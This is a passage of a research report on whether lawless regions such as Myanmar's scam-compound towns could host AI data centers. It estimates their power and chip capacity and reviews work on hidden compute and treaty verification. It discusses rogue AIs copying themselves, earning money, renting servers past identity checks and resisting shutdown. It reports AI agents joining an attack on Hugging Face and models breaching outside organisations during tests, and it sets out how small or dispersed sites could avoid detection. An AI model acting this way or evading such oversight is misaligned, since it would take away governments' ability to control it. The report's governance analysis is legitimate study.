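# Could ungoverned territories host AI computing at meaningful scale?

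## What the question asks, and the computing terms it depends on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on large numbers of specialised chips, most of which are in countries whose governments can license, tax and inspect data centers. Some other online businesses have settled where no government can do that. Myanmar's border with Thailand has scam compounds, which are guarded sites where workers, often trafficked, carry out online fraud or illegal gambling. Breakaway regions of the former Soviet Union have cryptocurrency mines, which are halls of computers that earn digital coins by doing enormous amounts of arithmetic. Both need electricity, machines, a data link and local rulers who leave them alone. An AI data center needs the same things, so perhaps it could operate in the same places. It is much less clear how large it could be and whether anyone would gain by it.

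The answer matters for how governments might control AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that hardware is the part of AI that states can most easily govern. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone can copy, while chips are physical objects that officials can count or withhold from buyers, and a few firms control the key steps in making them. This argument is weaker for chips that are already in places officials cannot reach.

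### Places and users

In this report, an ungoverned territory is an area where the recognised state cannot or does not enforce its law. The name is slightly misleading, because somebody usually rules. Near Myawaddy, on the Thai border, the Karen National Army, a militia that once served Myanmar's army as a border guard, controls land on which scam compounds operate. Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in the 1990s, has a parliament, a police force and a power company, but only a handful of states recognise it, and Georgian warrants have no force there. Libya has a recognised government, but rival authorities and armed groups hold much of the country, the grid has failed for long stretches, and a Tripoli court's ruling may have no effect a few hours' drive away. Abkhazia could offer someone installing computers a grid connection and something like a contract, while a militia can offer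 mainly guards. Any of these places becomes a haven when people use it to shelter an activity from enforcement elsewhere.

A weak state that still functions is different from an ungoverned territory. Ethiopia's state power company has sold hydropower to bitcoin miners under contract, and a miner there deals with a ministry, a customs office and a tax collector. Foreign governments can put pressure on such a state, and a chip exporter can ask who holds the license. Hosting AI abroad also doesn't require a lawless location. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centers, ranks a site in Johor, Malaysia, fifth by power among those it covers.

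Criminal syndicates are the most obvious users of a haven, since some are already based in one. A syndicate could use a model to defraud its victims, and with its own hardware it would not depend on providers that close suspicious accounts. Buyers barred by export law might also be interested. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the rules a year later. The last possible user is an AI system running outside its developer's control. People discuss this possibility seriously because of two disclosures in the summer of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported that about 700 agents from an OpenAI evaluation had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

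Very little published work is about any of these users. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat well-resourced states as the likely cheats and suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China could check on each other. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what size a hidden facility escapes an international agreement, and leave out legal and commercial obstacles. Applying figures from such studies to militia-held territory is a risky inference, because a state can pay for engineers, spare parts and power stations that a militia or syndicate may never get.

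### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Training is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. The training program runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to get output, such as the next word of an answer. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but Sastry and colleagues point out that inference uses most of the world's AI computing because so many people ask for answers.

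Both jobs run on accelerators, which are chips designed for AI arithmetic. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. A cluster is a group of accelerators linked fast enough to work on one job. (Sastry and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any computing power that acts as a single system, even across distant sites.) Large training runs need clusters because the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. Inference splits easily across rooms or countries because copies of a model answering separate questions do not need to exchange data.

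Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using roughly 20,000 chips of the generation before the H100 for 90 to 100 days.

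An H100's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Its peak is about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Patel and Nishball report that laboratories got up to 40% of the 16-bit peak on very large runs, and up to 35% of the 8-bit peak. A working rate of 40% of the 16-bit peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, is therefore somewhat cautious for a well-run cluster, since the best 8-bit runs would do about 1.7 times as well. It is probably too high for a badly run cluster, because frequent hardware faults considerably reduce the share of the peak achieved.

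The H100-equivalent is a common measure of computing capacity for chips of different makes and ages. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. To convert capacity into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides by the H100's peak 8-bit speed, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The measure is crude because it ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter more than arithmetic for some jobs.

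### From chips to megawatts

An H100 chip draws 700 watts. Patel and Nishball add about 575 watts per chip for the rest of the server (ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies), then roughly a tenth more for storage, switches and other supporting machines. The total is about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip before cooling. Engineers express cooling and other building losses as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every 100 watts of computing needs another 20 watts of overhead.

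Most published estimates of the power needed for each H100 run from about 1 to 1.5 kW, and some are higher, mostly because they include different equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW. That is low even for the server alone, since NVIDIA's datasheet gives the eight-chip machine a maximum of about 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW a chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page multiplies the chip's power by 1.82 for the server and by 1.14 for cooling, the average for specialised AI sites in 2023, which gives about 1.45 kW. Epoch AI's separate method for its database of large sites also counts the equipment between servers and assumes a hot day at full load. Applied to an H100, it gives 1.7 to 2.0 kW. Real sites need similar amounts of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 chips and a power requirement of 300 megawatts (MW) in March 2025,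 or 1.5 kW a chip.

A working figure of 1.4 kW for each H100-equivalent, cooling included, is reasonable for an efficient site and puts about 700 H100-equivalents on one megawatt. A hall in a hot country with improvised cooling would need closer to 2 kW for each, while newer chips need less because they do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) page estimates 946 MW of computing equipment for 1.112 million H100-equivalents at xAI's second Memphis site, or about 0.85 kW each before cooling. A haven might not be able to get newer chips, and with older ones it would burn more fuel for the same computing. Epoch AI finds that large sites typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so a site uses less energy over a year than its peak suggests, but its generators or grid line still have to cover that peak.

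### A ladder of sizes

The sizes compared below are mostly a factor of ten apart, so a factor of two in power per chip matters less. The table runs from a server with eight accelerators, the smallest unit a buyer normally gets, to the largest site in operation. The power column uses 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent, except in the last row. The final column shows how long each size would take to repeat GPT-4's training at the working rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per H100-equivalent, on the optimistic assumption that running the chips together causes no further loss.

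| H100-equivalents | What it looks like | Power | Time to repeat GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One server weighing 130 kg | 11 kW | About 210 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre shipping container | 140 kW | 17 years |
| 1,000 | A small hall with rooftop or ground-level chillers | 1.4 MW | 20 months |
| 10,000 | A building of about 2,000 square metres with cooling towers | 14 MW | Two months |
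| 100,000 | A campus | 140 MW | Six days |
| 1.1 million | Colossus 2 | 946 MW before cooling | Half a day, on paper |

The smallest installations take up little space. NVIDIA's manual lists the eight-chip server as 36 centimetres high, 48 wide and 90 deep, so a few people can carry one into a villa. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a single container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. At 1,000, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 10,000, the cooling plant is conspicuously large for the building. Their analysis finds that satellite detection becomes dependable at roughly 10,000.

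A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is industrial in scale. It needs 130 to 150 MW, depending on what one counts, and Patel and Nishball's figure for its yearly energy use implies about 180 MW with cooling. They estimate that the servers alone cost more than $4 billion. A site of that size was the world's largest in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Today Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, while Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, draws the most power, about 1,037 MW according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

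### What would count as meaningful scale

Whether an ungoverned territory could host AI computing "at meaningful scale" depends on what the computing is for, so the same site can meet one reasonable definition of that scale but not another.

The most demanding test is training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable that exists at the time. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a haven that equalled the leader and then stopped building would have less than a tenth of the leader's capacity two years later. Passing this test even once would be difficult, and staying at the frontier would require building as fast as the richest companies in the world.

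Training runs well below the frontier can worry governments, but there is little agreement on how large a run has to be to be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit training above a fixed size, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the working rate, 100 H100-equivalents in one container would reach the lowest ceiling in about 290 days, and reaching the highest in the same time would take 100,000. Whether a single container is a concern therefore depends on which ceiling one accepts. Frontier training is a better test of a haven's reach because it does not depend on settling that dispute, but a site that fails the test is not necessarily harmless.

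A second test is whether a haven could run enough copies of a capable model to matter. Nobody there would need to train a model, because developers publish the parameters of some strong models, and anyone with the hardware can run these open-weight models. The number of copies needed depends on the job. A fraud ring might need only enough to do the work of its few hundred typists, while a service meant to rival the commercial chatbots would need capacity for millions of users. For an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, a handful of running copies might be enough to matter, if they could keep themselves going and earn money. Separate copies don't need fast links between them, so ten containers in ten places would be about as useful as ten side by side.

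The last test is whether the haven offers something that its user could not get more easily elsewhere. Electricity, technicians, spare parts and network connections are nearly always better in a place with working institutions. A haven's advantage is protection from court orders, seizure of the machines and demands for the customer list. This matters mainly to users who would otherwise lose their machines. A syndicate whose landlords already keep the police away, for example, gains little from having chips in the next building if an ordinary hosting company will rent it the same chips by the hour without asking what they are for.

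## Four answers and the case for each

People who study hidden or uncontrolled AI computing have given four answers that apply to ungoverned territory. Some argue that serious AI depends on industry that only functioning states have, so a lawless region could never host much of it. Others reply that even a small installation can matter, and that one could be put almost anywhere. A third answer is that many small sites exchanging data over ordinary internet connections can do the work of one large site. Finally, some of the literature on cloud computing implies that territory doesn't matter, because anyone who wants AI chips can rent or buy them in ordinary places.

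Most of these writers wanted to know whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI. Others debated whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had escaped its developer, or what a cloud company should know about its customers. None had militias or breakaway republics in mind.

### Serious AI depends on a functioning state

The most detailed support for this answer comes from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which examines whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents from treaty inspectors on the seabed. Like a militia's valley, the seabed is hard to get people and parts to. The study found that electricity would not be an obstacle, since undersea cables already carry much larger loads, and that cooling would be easier than on land. Connecting the chips would be harder, because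 the cluster would need hundreds of network switches packed close enough for short cables to reach, but a determined state could pay for that.

Repairs were the worst problem. Faults interrupt a very large training run every few hours, and often a technician has to unplug a connector, clean it and plug it back in. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Few of the servers failed, but nobody could repair those that did until a ship raised the capsule. A state could install enough spare chips and links to work around failures, but training would take much longer. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could train at frontier scale this way, and only if it cared more about concealment than about cost or speed.

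If doing without repairs takes a rich state's resources, a militia or a crime syndicate presumably can't manage it. However, Teague and colleagues also think that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a much easier hiding place than the sea, because staff and equipment can come and go. They add that tens of thousands of firms worldwide can do the construction work for a normal data center. In Myawaddy a technician could walk up to the broken machine, but it's unclear whether anyone nearby would know how to fix it or whether the spare part would arrive. The electricity supply is also in doubt, because an undersea site draws its power from a grid on shore, and many havens don't have a reliable one.

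Chip supply is a second argument for this answer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to find it easier to track new chips than to find hidden sites, because so few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. No haven could produce its own accelerators, so it would have to get them all from this supply chain. But Koopmanschap and Barten are describing a treaty under which officials follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments have not agreed to anything like that.

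There is also an argument from visibility. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a post by avturchin on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an AI that has escaped its owners and must hide, improve itself, and gather money and computing power all at once. These tasks conflict, because large training runs would make the AI easier to notice, but without them it would fall behind other AIs. A reader objected that secret training is not difficult, since the public knows nothing about the training runs of several start-up laboratories. In reply, avturchin granted this but said that whoever supplies those laboratories with data centers presumably knows who they are. That reply is weaker for a haven, where the landlord may know who the tenant is and have no reason to tell anyone.

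Someone who gives this answer is relying on five claims:

- The AI that matters is at or near the frontier, and producing it takes a very large cluster.
- A territory without a working utility cannot power and cool such a cluster.
- Accelerators cannot reach such a place in the necessary numbers.
- Skilled staff and spare parts cannot reach it reliably either.
- A site of that size cannot stay hidden, and somebody would stop it after finding it.

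### A small installation is enough

The case for small sites starts from the other half of what Koopmanschap and Barten found. They split treaty enforcement into three jobs: watching known facilities, keeping new chips under control, and finding undeclared facilities. The search for undeclared facilities breaks down first as sites get smaller, partly because inspectors have far more buildings to check. They expect the search to get harder, since better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability and newer chips fit the same computing into less space. They take no view on how small a dangerous site could be. They conclude only that if a little computing is enough to break an agreement, inspectors probably won't find it.

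Many of those who think a little computing is enough worry about AI systems running themselves. Segerie (2024), then at a Paris centre for AI safety, set off a long debate with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It concerns an AI that copies itself from computer to computer, earns the money to keep running and adapts to avoid being shut down. Segerie argues that an AI that earns more than its chips cost to rent can pay for another copy, which can do the same, so the number of copies grows quickly before levelling off. He also argues that once people are sharing a model's parameters on the internet, nobody can delete every copy, and the AI "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". He thought the earliest versions might be too dumb to survive a serious effort against them. For an AI able to hide and resist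 shutdown, he put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of human control at 60%.

Other participants in the forum debate disputed how far this could go. One argued that a larger population of AIs would be easier to notice and shut down, and that authorities could stop AIs from paying for computing more easily than they could stop the crimes that earned the money. The reply's author accepted that the world could deny rogue AIs most of the chip supply, and said he was not claiming that they could gain even 5% of all chips, compete with a well-funded company or do great damage on their own. He argued instead that roughly human-level AIs, working in many small, separate groups, might be hard to eradicate completely even if governments made a concerted effort. He compared them to insurgencies and hacker networks, which have often survived determined campaigns against them.

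This narrow version is the strongest one. Eradication has to succeed everywhere, so a few servers in one place that no police force can reach might be enough to defeat it. A fraud syndicate could also manage with a few servers, since it would not need the best model available.

The weakness of this answer is that an undetectable site may not matter much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves small sites alone. It proposes checks for the use of thousands of chips over several months, so that officials can watch frontier development and mass deployment without intruding on smaller users. If that threshold is right, a haven with a dozen servers is at most a problem for ordinary police work.

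The case for small installations therefore depends on these claims:

- A capable model already exists as a file that the user can get, because its developer published it or someone stole it.
- A few servers are enough to run it.
- A few servers need so little power and maintenance that almost any guarded building would do.
- A handful of copies can earn enough, or do enough harm, to matter.

### Many small sites can do the work of a large one

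Low-communication training loosens the usual requirement that the chips in a training run exchange results constantly. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of what changed, average the changes and continue from the result. An ordinary internet connection may be enough for these exchanges.

Two groups say this could change who can train large models, but they have opposite feelings about it. The developers are mostly start-ups that want to weaken the largest companies' hold on AI. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimate that the most prominent of them had raised about $145 million. Two of these start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had by then trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips in different continents, over typical internet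 connections. The models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size, and Kryś and colleagues leave open whether the method or the developers' priorities were to blame. A more recent paper by developers, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), argues that networks of smaller actors can train capable models if training can be broken into pieces that consumer hardware can handle. The paper presents this as a direct attack on the concentration of computing that makes AI governable.

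Governance researchers worry about the same prospect. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors take part with nobody in charge. A court can order the owner of a distributed run to stop it, but a fully decentralised run might have no off-switch. No training system was fully decentralised when they wrote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls dispersed training the strongest sceptical argument that supporters of compute governance must answer, and warns that if the method keeps scaling, large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes a similar point about inference, that many small deployments could together use as much computing as one frontier site while each remained too small to notice.

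Rahman (2026) makes the most specific claim, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed strict international limits on AI training. He imagines a wealthy developer that tries to break such limits while inspectors search for its sites. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the level at which the proposed rules would require registration, and the sites communicate over household-grade internet. His simulation suggests that the developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training, though at a much higher cost than training in one building. The cost rises steeply for the largest runs.

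Several of Rahman's assumptions fit a haven badly. He lets the run last up to two years, which makes sense only because the treaty he imagines has slowed everyone else down. At today's rate of progress, he calculates, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. He also assumes a developer with plenty of money and good training data. The largest published run of this kind used about a hundredth of the computing he thinks feasible, so he is extrapolating a long way. But he argues that a run can continue when some sites are lost for a time, which would help an operator whose power often fails.

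Dispersal also makes the chip problem worse, because a dispersed run wastes some of its computing and so needs more accelerators than a concentrated one. For this reason, Rahman thinks tracking chips would be one of the best defences. Kryś and colleagues agree that low-communication training doesn't reduce the need for computing. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because those companies can adopt any improvement the start-ups find.

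It is also unclear why the small sites should be in a haven. Rahman's developer hides among ordinary homes and businesses in countries that enforce the treaty. If that works, a militia's protection adds little. Some of the sites might have to move to a haven if inspections in governed countries became very effective.

The claims behind this answer are:

- Low-communication training works at far larger scales than anyone has publicly shown.
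- The connections available at each site can carry the updates.
- The operator can get more chips than a single large site would need.
- Sites can fail or disappear without ruining the run.
- Many sites, and everyone who works at them, can escape notice for months.

### Territory is beside the point

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a practice known as know-your-customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose similar checks for companies that supply computing power. Most of these are cloud companies, which rent out machines over the internet, often to customers in other countries. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that such checks are practical because cloud companies already collect names, payment details and records of how hard the machines are working, although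 they generally can't see what a customer is running. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further. They want governments to be able to pause AI development, and would require cloud companies to refuse large amounts of computing to anyone whose identity the companies had not verified.

These writers are arguing for customer checks, not claiming that lawless territory is irrelevant. Their case against havens follows from the problem they want to fix, since a person who can rent powerful machines without proving who they are doesn't need to ship any to Myanmar. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks was not moving fast enough to stop someone from splitting a training run among several cloud companies. In the forum debate about rogue AI, one participant said they had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without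 any identity check. Another thought that companies willing to host a customer's own machines without asking many questions probably exist in many parts of the world.

A fictional scenario illustrates how little a haven may add. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, which branches off from the earlier fictional forecast *AI 2027*, describes self-copying AIs that spread by earning money and renting machines from ordinary cloud companies. Governments eventually demand thorough identity checks, over the objections of companies that profit from the AIs' business, but many of the AIs get past the checks. They still lack the computing power for serious self-improvement. The story is not evidence that any of this would happen, but the uncontrolled AIs in it number about a million without relying on a warlord to shelter them.

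Stricter checks would not necessarily send customers to the havens. The proposals mostly concern people who want large amounts of computing, above a threshold that governments would set, so someone renting a few servers might notice no difference. The customers most likely to be refused are those who want thousands of chips, and a haven is least able to serve them if power, parts and staff are as scarce there as sceptics think. Some customers may want too much computing to rent it without being checked, but little enough for a haven to supply. Nobody in this literature estimates how many there are.

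The answer rests on these claims:

- Some companies will go on renting or hosting enough machines without a reliable identity check.
- Renting is cheaper and more dependable than running machines in a lawless place.
- A customer who loses an account can move to another company without losing much.

### Where the four answers conflict

It is possible to accept more than one of these answers. A person could think that frontier training needs a functioning state, and also that one server in a guarded villa could do real harm. The actual disagreements come down to six questions:

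1. How much computing does the user need? If only frontier training matters, the case for needing a functioning state is strong. If a few copies of a published model matter, most of that case is irrelevant. Measurements can show what a capable model needs to run, but they can't show how much harm a government should tolerate before it acts.

2. Can accelerators reach such places in quantity? Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about controlling new chips, but they assume a tracking system that doesn't exist. Participants in the forum debate pointed to the many chips already in circulation that nobody tracks. Anyone who wants to spread a training run over small sites needs a better supply than someone who wants one villa's worth.

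3. Can anyone keep the machines powered and working? Teague and colleagues found repairs harder than electricity, but they were thinking of a state that could lay a cable from its own grid. In a haven the order of difficulty may be different. The answer also depends on the job, because a broken connector can interrupt a whole training run but may only take one copy of a model offline.

4. Does dispersed training work at large scale over poor connections? Rahman thinks that it would work over household internet. Kryś and colleagues are less sure that the method can keep up with the frontier. Neither considers a group of sites that all depend on unreliable generators and one cross-border link.

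5. Would anyone find the site, and what would happen then? Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment of detection. That is reasonable for a study of treaties, where a government can send inspectors or threaten another government, but a militia that already tolerates scam compounds may not care that a satellite has photographed its latest tenant.

6. What would a haven offer to someone who can rent? While checks on customers stay loose, probably very little. If governments tighten them, the answer depends on whether a haven can supply computing on the scale at which the checks begin to apply.

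## How much electricity scam compounds and mining sites use

The best evidence of how much electricity reached scam compounds comes from Thailand, which supplied much of their power for years. The state-owned Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA) knew how much it was selling across the border, and officials gave reporters many of the figures when the Thai government cut the lines, first in 2023 and more widely in 2025. Most of these figures cover entire border towns, not just the compounds.

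### What Thailand sold across the border

The figure that comes closest to describing a single site is for Shwe Kokko, a town near Myawaddy that a Chinese-run company developed jointly with the Karen National Army. Phaicharoen and Boonreak, in *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar*, reported in June 2023 that the town had a contract for 8 MW. Petchkaew, in *The world’s cyber scam hub in Myanmar gets even dirtier*, gives the same figure and says it was about to rise to 10 MW. The contract sets only the maximum the town could draw, and it covered casinos, restaurants and flats as well as scam offices. The town as a whole was probably using most of its 8 MW, since a supplier has little reason to enlarge a connection that has plenty to spare.

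Phaicharoen and Boonreak also found a much larger total of 43.75 MW in the PEA's database, from contracts among Thailand, Myanmar and Laos since 2016. The contracts covered 21 "power grids" in Myanmar, or about 2 MW per connection, and the buyers included ordinary border communities. The total is useful mainly as a rough ceiling on cross-border supply, because not all of the connections were still in use when Thailand acted again. By January 2025, the PEA was supplying Myanmar at only five points, according to The Nation's *PEA clarifies on supply of electricity to border areas of neighbouring countries* (2025).

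On 5 February 2025, Thailand switched off five points that supplied electricity to Myanmar. They had been carrying a combined 20.37 MW, according to the Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA) in Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar's scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Two of the points served Myawaddy, two served Tachileik, a city farther north, and one served the small town of Payathonzu. In Tachileik alone, the cut affected about 7,500 households, 45 schools and five hospitals, according to local sources cited in the Bangkok Post's *Myanmar towns powered down but not out* (2025). The 20 MW therefore supplied three towns, and the compounds' share of it is unknown.

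It is not clear which compounds were on those lines. Prachatai, a Thai news outlet, pointed out that the PEA had ended its contracts for direct supply to Shwe Kokko and to KK Park, another large compound near Myawaddy, before the cut. Yet on the night of 5 February about 40% of Shwe Kokko's usual lights were off, notably in its high-rises, so some Thai electricity had evidently still been reaching the town. Burma News International's *Telecom Scamming Operations Restart in Shwe Kokko* gives one possible explanation, that Thai supply at least partly resumed a few months after the 2023 cut. Power could also have come through Myawaddy. One of the companies buying Thai electricity there belonged to the Karen National Army, and the activist group Justice For Myanmar calls it a key supplier to the compounds.

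Justice For Myanmar tried to work out how much power the scam industry used. Its report *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025) concluded that outsiders cannot separate the compounds' share from everyone else's. The group thinks Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA) could, because a compound that works around the clock should raise night-time demand above what homes and shops would use. The PEA did not answer the group's questions.

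### Supply from Myanmar's own grid and from Laos

The compounds may have received electricity from Myanmar's national grid as well as from Thailand. Data that Justice For Myanmar obtained from Myanmar's electricity ministry show that the grid's supply to Karen State, which includes Myawaddy, rose from about 20 MW in 2019 to 58 MW in 2022, while supply to the country as a whole fell by 10%. The group suggests that the army, which seized power in 2021, may have been selling electricity to the compounds. If the entire increase went to them, they gained about 38 MW. The true amount is almost certainly smaller, because the figures cover the whole state, including its capital and many other towns.

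This supply began to fall in 2023 as Myanmar's power shortage grew worse. Frontier Myanmar reports that large parts of Myawaddy have had no formal electricity since fighting damaged a substation that December. A regional energy expert told Justice For Myanmar that a buyer was unlikely to get significant amounts of power from the national grid by 2025.

Tachileik also buys electricity from Laos. Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025) reports that Laos announced a reduction from 30 to 13 MW on 7 February, two days after the Thai cut. The 30 MW may have been higher than normal, because a Thai governor had just said that Tachileik was increasing its imports from Laos to replace the power it had lost. Both figures cover the whole city.

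### Checking the figures against the utility's income

When officials give reporters a figure in megawatts, they may mean a peak, a contract limit or an average. The PEA's income provides a check. Dividing a year's revenue by the price per kilowatt-hour gives the kilowatt-hours sold, and dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power in kilowatts.

Thailand's interior minister said the sales to Myanmar brought in about 600 million baht a year, which matches the 50 million a month in Radio Free Asia's report. A week earlier, a PEA deputy governor had said 800 million. The Nation puts the PEA's total sales at 170 billion units (kWh) for about 600 billion baht, an average of about 3.5 baht a unit. At that price, 600 million baht a year buys about 170 million units, an average load of 19 MW, while the 800 million figure implies 26 MW.

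Both results are close enough to 20.37 MW to rule out a large mistake in the official figure. They are approximate because they use the average price across all the PEA's customers, and buyers in Myanmar may have paid a different price. At 4.5 baht a unit, for example, the two revenue figures would imply 15 and 20 MW. The revenue figures may differ because the larger one includes sales through a third connection at Tachileik, which the PEA stopped supplying in 2024 over unpaid bills.

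The check also suggests that demand was unusually steady. A town normally uses much less power before dawn than in the evening, so its average is well below its peak. If 20.37 MW was the most these lines carried, an average of even 15 MW means people were using them heavily at all hours. Compounds working night shifts could explain this, but so could a shortage in which customers took all the power they could get.

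### Generators, then a few solar panels

The compounds had generators before either cut. In 2023, the chief of the Thai district opposite Shwe Kokko said the town had five to ten of them. After the power went off, wealthy businesses and Chinese residents bought their own, according to Burma News International's *Shwe Kokko city, notorious as gambling hub, rely on generators*. The town kept growing after the cut. Satellite images examined by Justice For Myanmar show more than a hundred new structures at Shwe Kokko's main development between December 2022 and December 2024.

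After the 2025 cut, Petchkaew found diesel generators rated at 450 kilovolt-amperes (kVA) in the town's residential areas and at more than 800 kVA in its business district. A kilovolt-ampere usually corresponds to about 0.8 kW of usable power, so the two kinds can supply roughly 360 and 640 kW. Thirteen of the larger ones at full output would replace the old 8 MW connection.

One worker told Petchkaew that a single big business had over a hundred such generators, a claim she could not verify. A hundred of the larger kind could supply 64 MW, eight times what the whole town had been getting from Thailand, so the worker was probably exaggerating or counting much smaller machines. Counting generators also overstates power use. A worker at Yulong Bay Park, a nearby compound, described lines of large generators taking turns so that the offices never lost power, which means that some were always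 idle. The main constraint is fuel supply, and the cost of fuel for an AI site is a separate calculation.

The compounds adopted solar power much more slowly than ordinary residents did. In March 2025, Justice For Myanmar could not find rooftop panels on any compound in satellite images. By December, the research group C4ADS had examined images of 21 compounds around Myawaddy for an Associated Press investigation, *Myanmar Declares a 'Zero Tolerance' Policy for Cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025). The group found construction or expansion since January at 14 of them, and some solar panels, but the investigation does not give the panels' capacity. A rescue worker in Myawaddy told The Japan Times (2025) that three out of four people there now relied on solar, but household panels are not evidence of what a compound could run.

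Shwe Kokko has changed since all of these measurements were made. Myanmar's military government announced a crackdown there on 25 May 2026, and by July it claimed to have demolished 69 buildings. Myanmar Witness' *Shwe Kokko Scam Compound* (2026) found inconsistencies in the official account, including AI-edited images, and residents quoted in Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* say the business continues. Some operators have moved. Karen News' *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026) reports that in July they were quickly building new compounds outside Payathonzu, with hundreds of workers active day and night on generator power.

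### What one compound needs

A scam office uses little electricity. Petchkaew describes one at Yulong Bay Park with more than 500 workers, hundreds of computers, two phones for each worker in one department, and air conditioning in every room. If each worker accounts for 150 watts for a computer and screen, 20 watts for phones, and 180 watts for cooling and lighting, the office would need about 175 kW. That could power roughly 120 H100-equivalents, or slightly more than one shipping container of AI servers.

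On the same assumptions, a compound with 5,000 workers would need about 1.8 MW for its offices, and perhaps twice that with dormitories, kitchens and shops. A large compound would therefore use a little more power than the 1,000-chip hall. The estimate is rough, but it is consistent with what a karaoke manager in Shwe Kokko told Petchkaew, that the casinos and scam operations could keep going "without demanding big power" after the cut.

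The table converts each figure to computing capacity at 700 H100-equivalents per megawatt, as if all the power went to AI. In the towns, that would mean turning off everything else that uses electricity.

| What the figure covers | Date | Power | H100-equivalents it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scam office with 500 workers (estimate) | 2025 | 0.2 MW | 120 |
| Shwe Kokko, the whole town | 2023 | 8 MW | 5,600 |
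| Thai supply to Myawaddy, Tachileik and Payathonzu | February 2025 | 20 MW | 14,000 |
| Lao supply to Tachileik, before and after the reduction | February 2025 | 30 and 13 MW | 21,000 and 9,000 |
| Contracts for 21 cross-border connections | 2023 | 44 MW | 31,000 |
| National grid supply to all of Karen State | 2022 | 58 MW | 41,000 |

The Shwe Kokko row is the most useful, because a militia and its business partners arranged that much power for one place they controlled. That power could run 5,600 H100-equivalents, more than the hall holds but fewer than the 10,000-chip building. At the working rate, those chips could repeat GPT-4's training in a little under four months. None of the power supplies in the table could run the 100,000-chip campus, even if whole towns or an entire state were switched off to free up electricity.

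### Mines in breakaway and sanctioned places

Cryptocurrency mines are a better guide than scam compounds to how much electricity a haven can supply, because miners spend most of their money on electricity. A bitcoin mine's load is also easy to estimate by multiplying the number of machines by the power each one draws, since the machines run at full power day and night.

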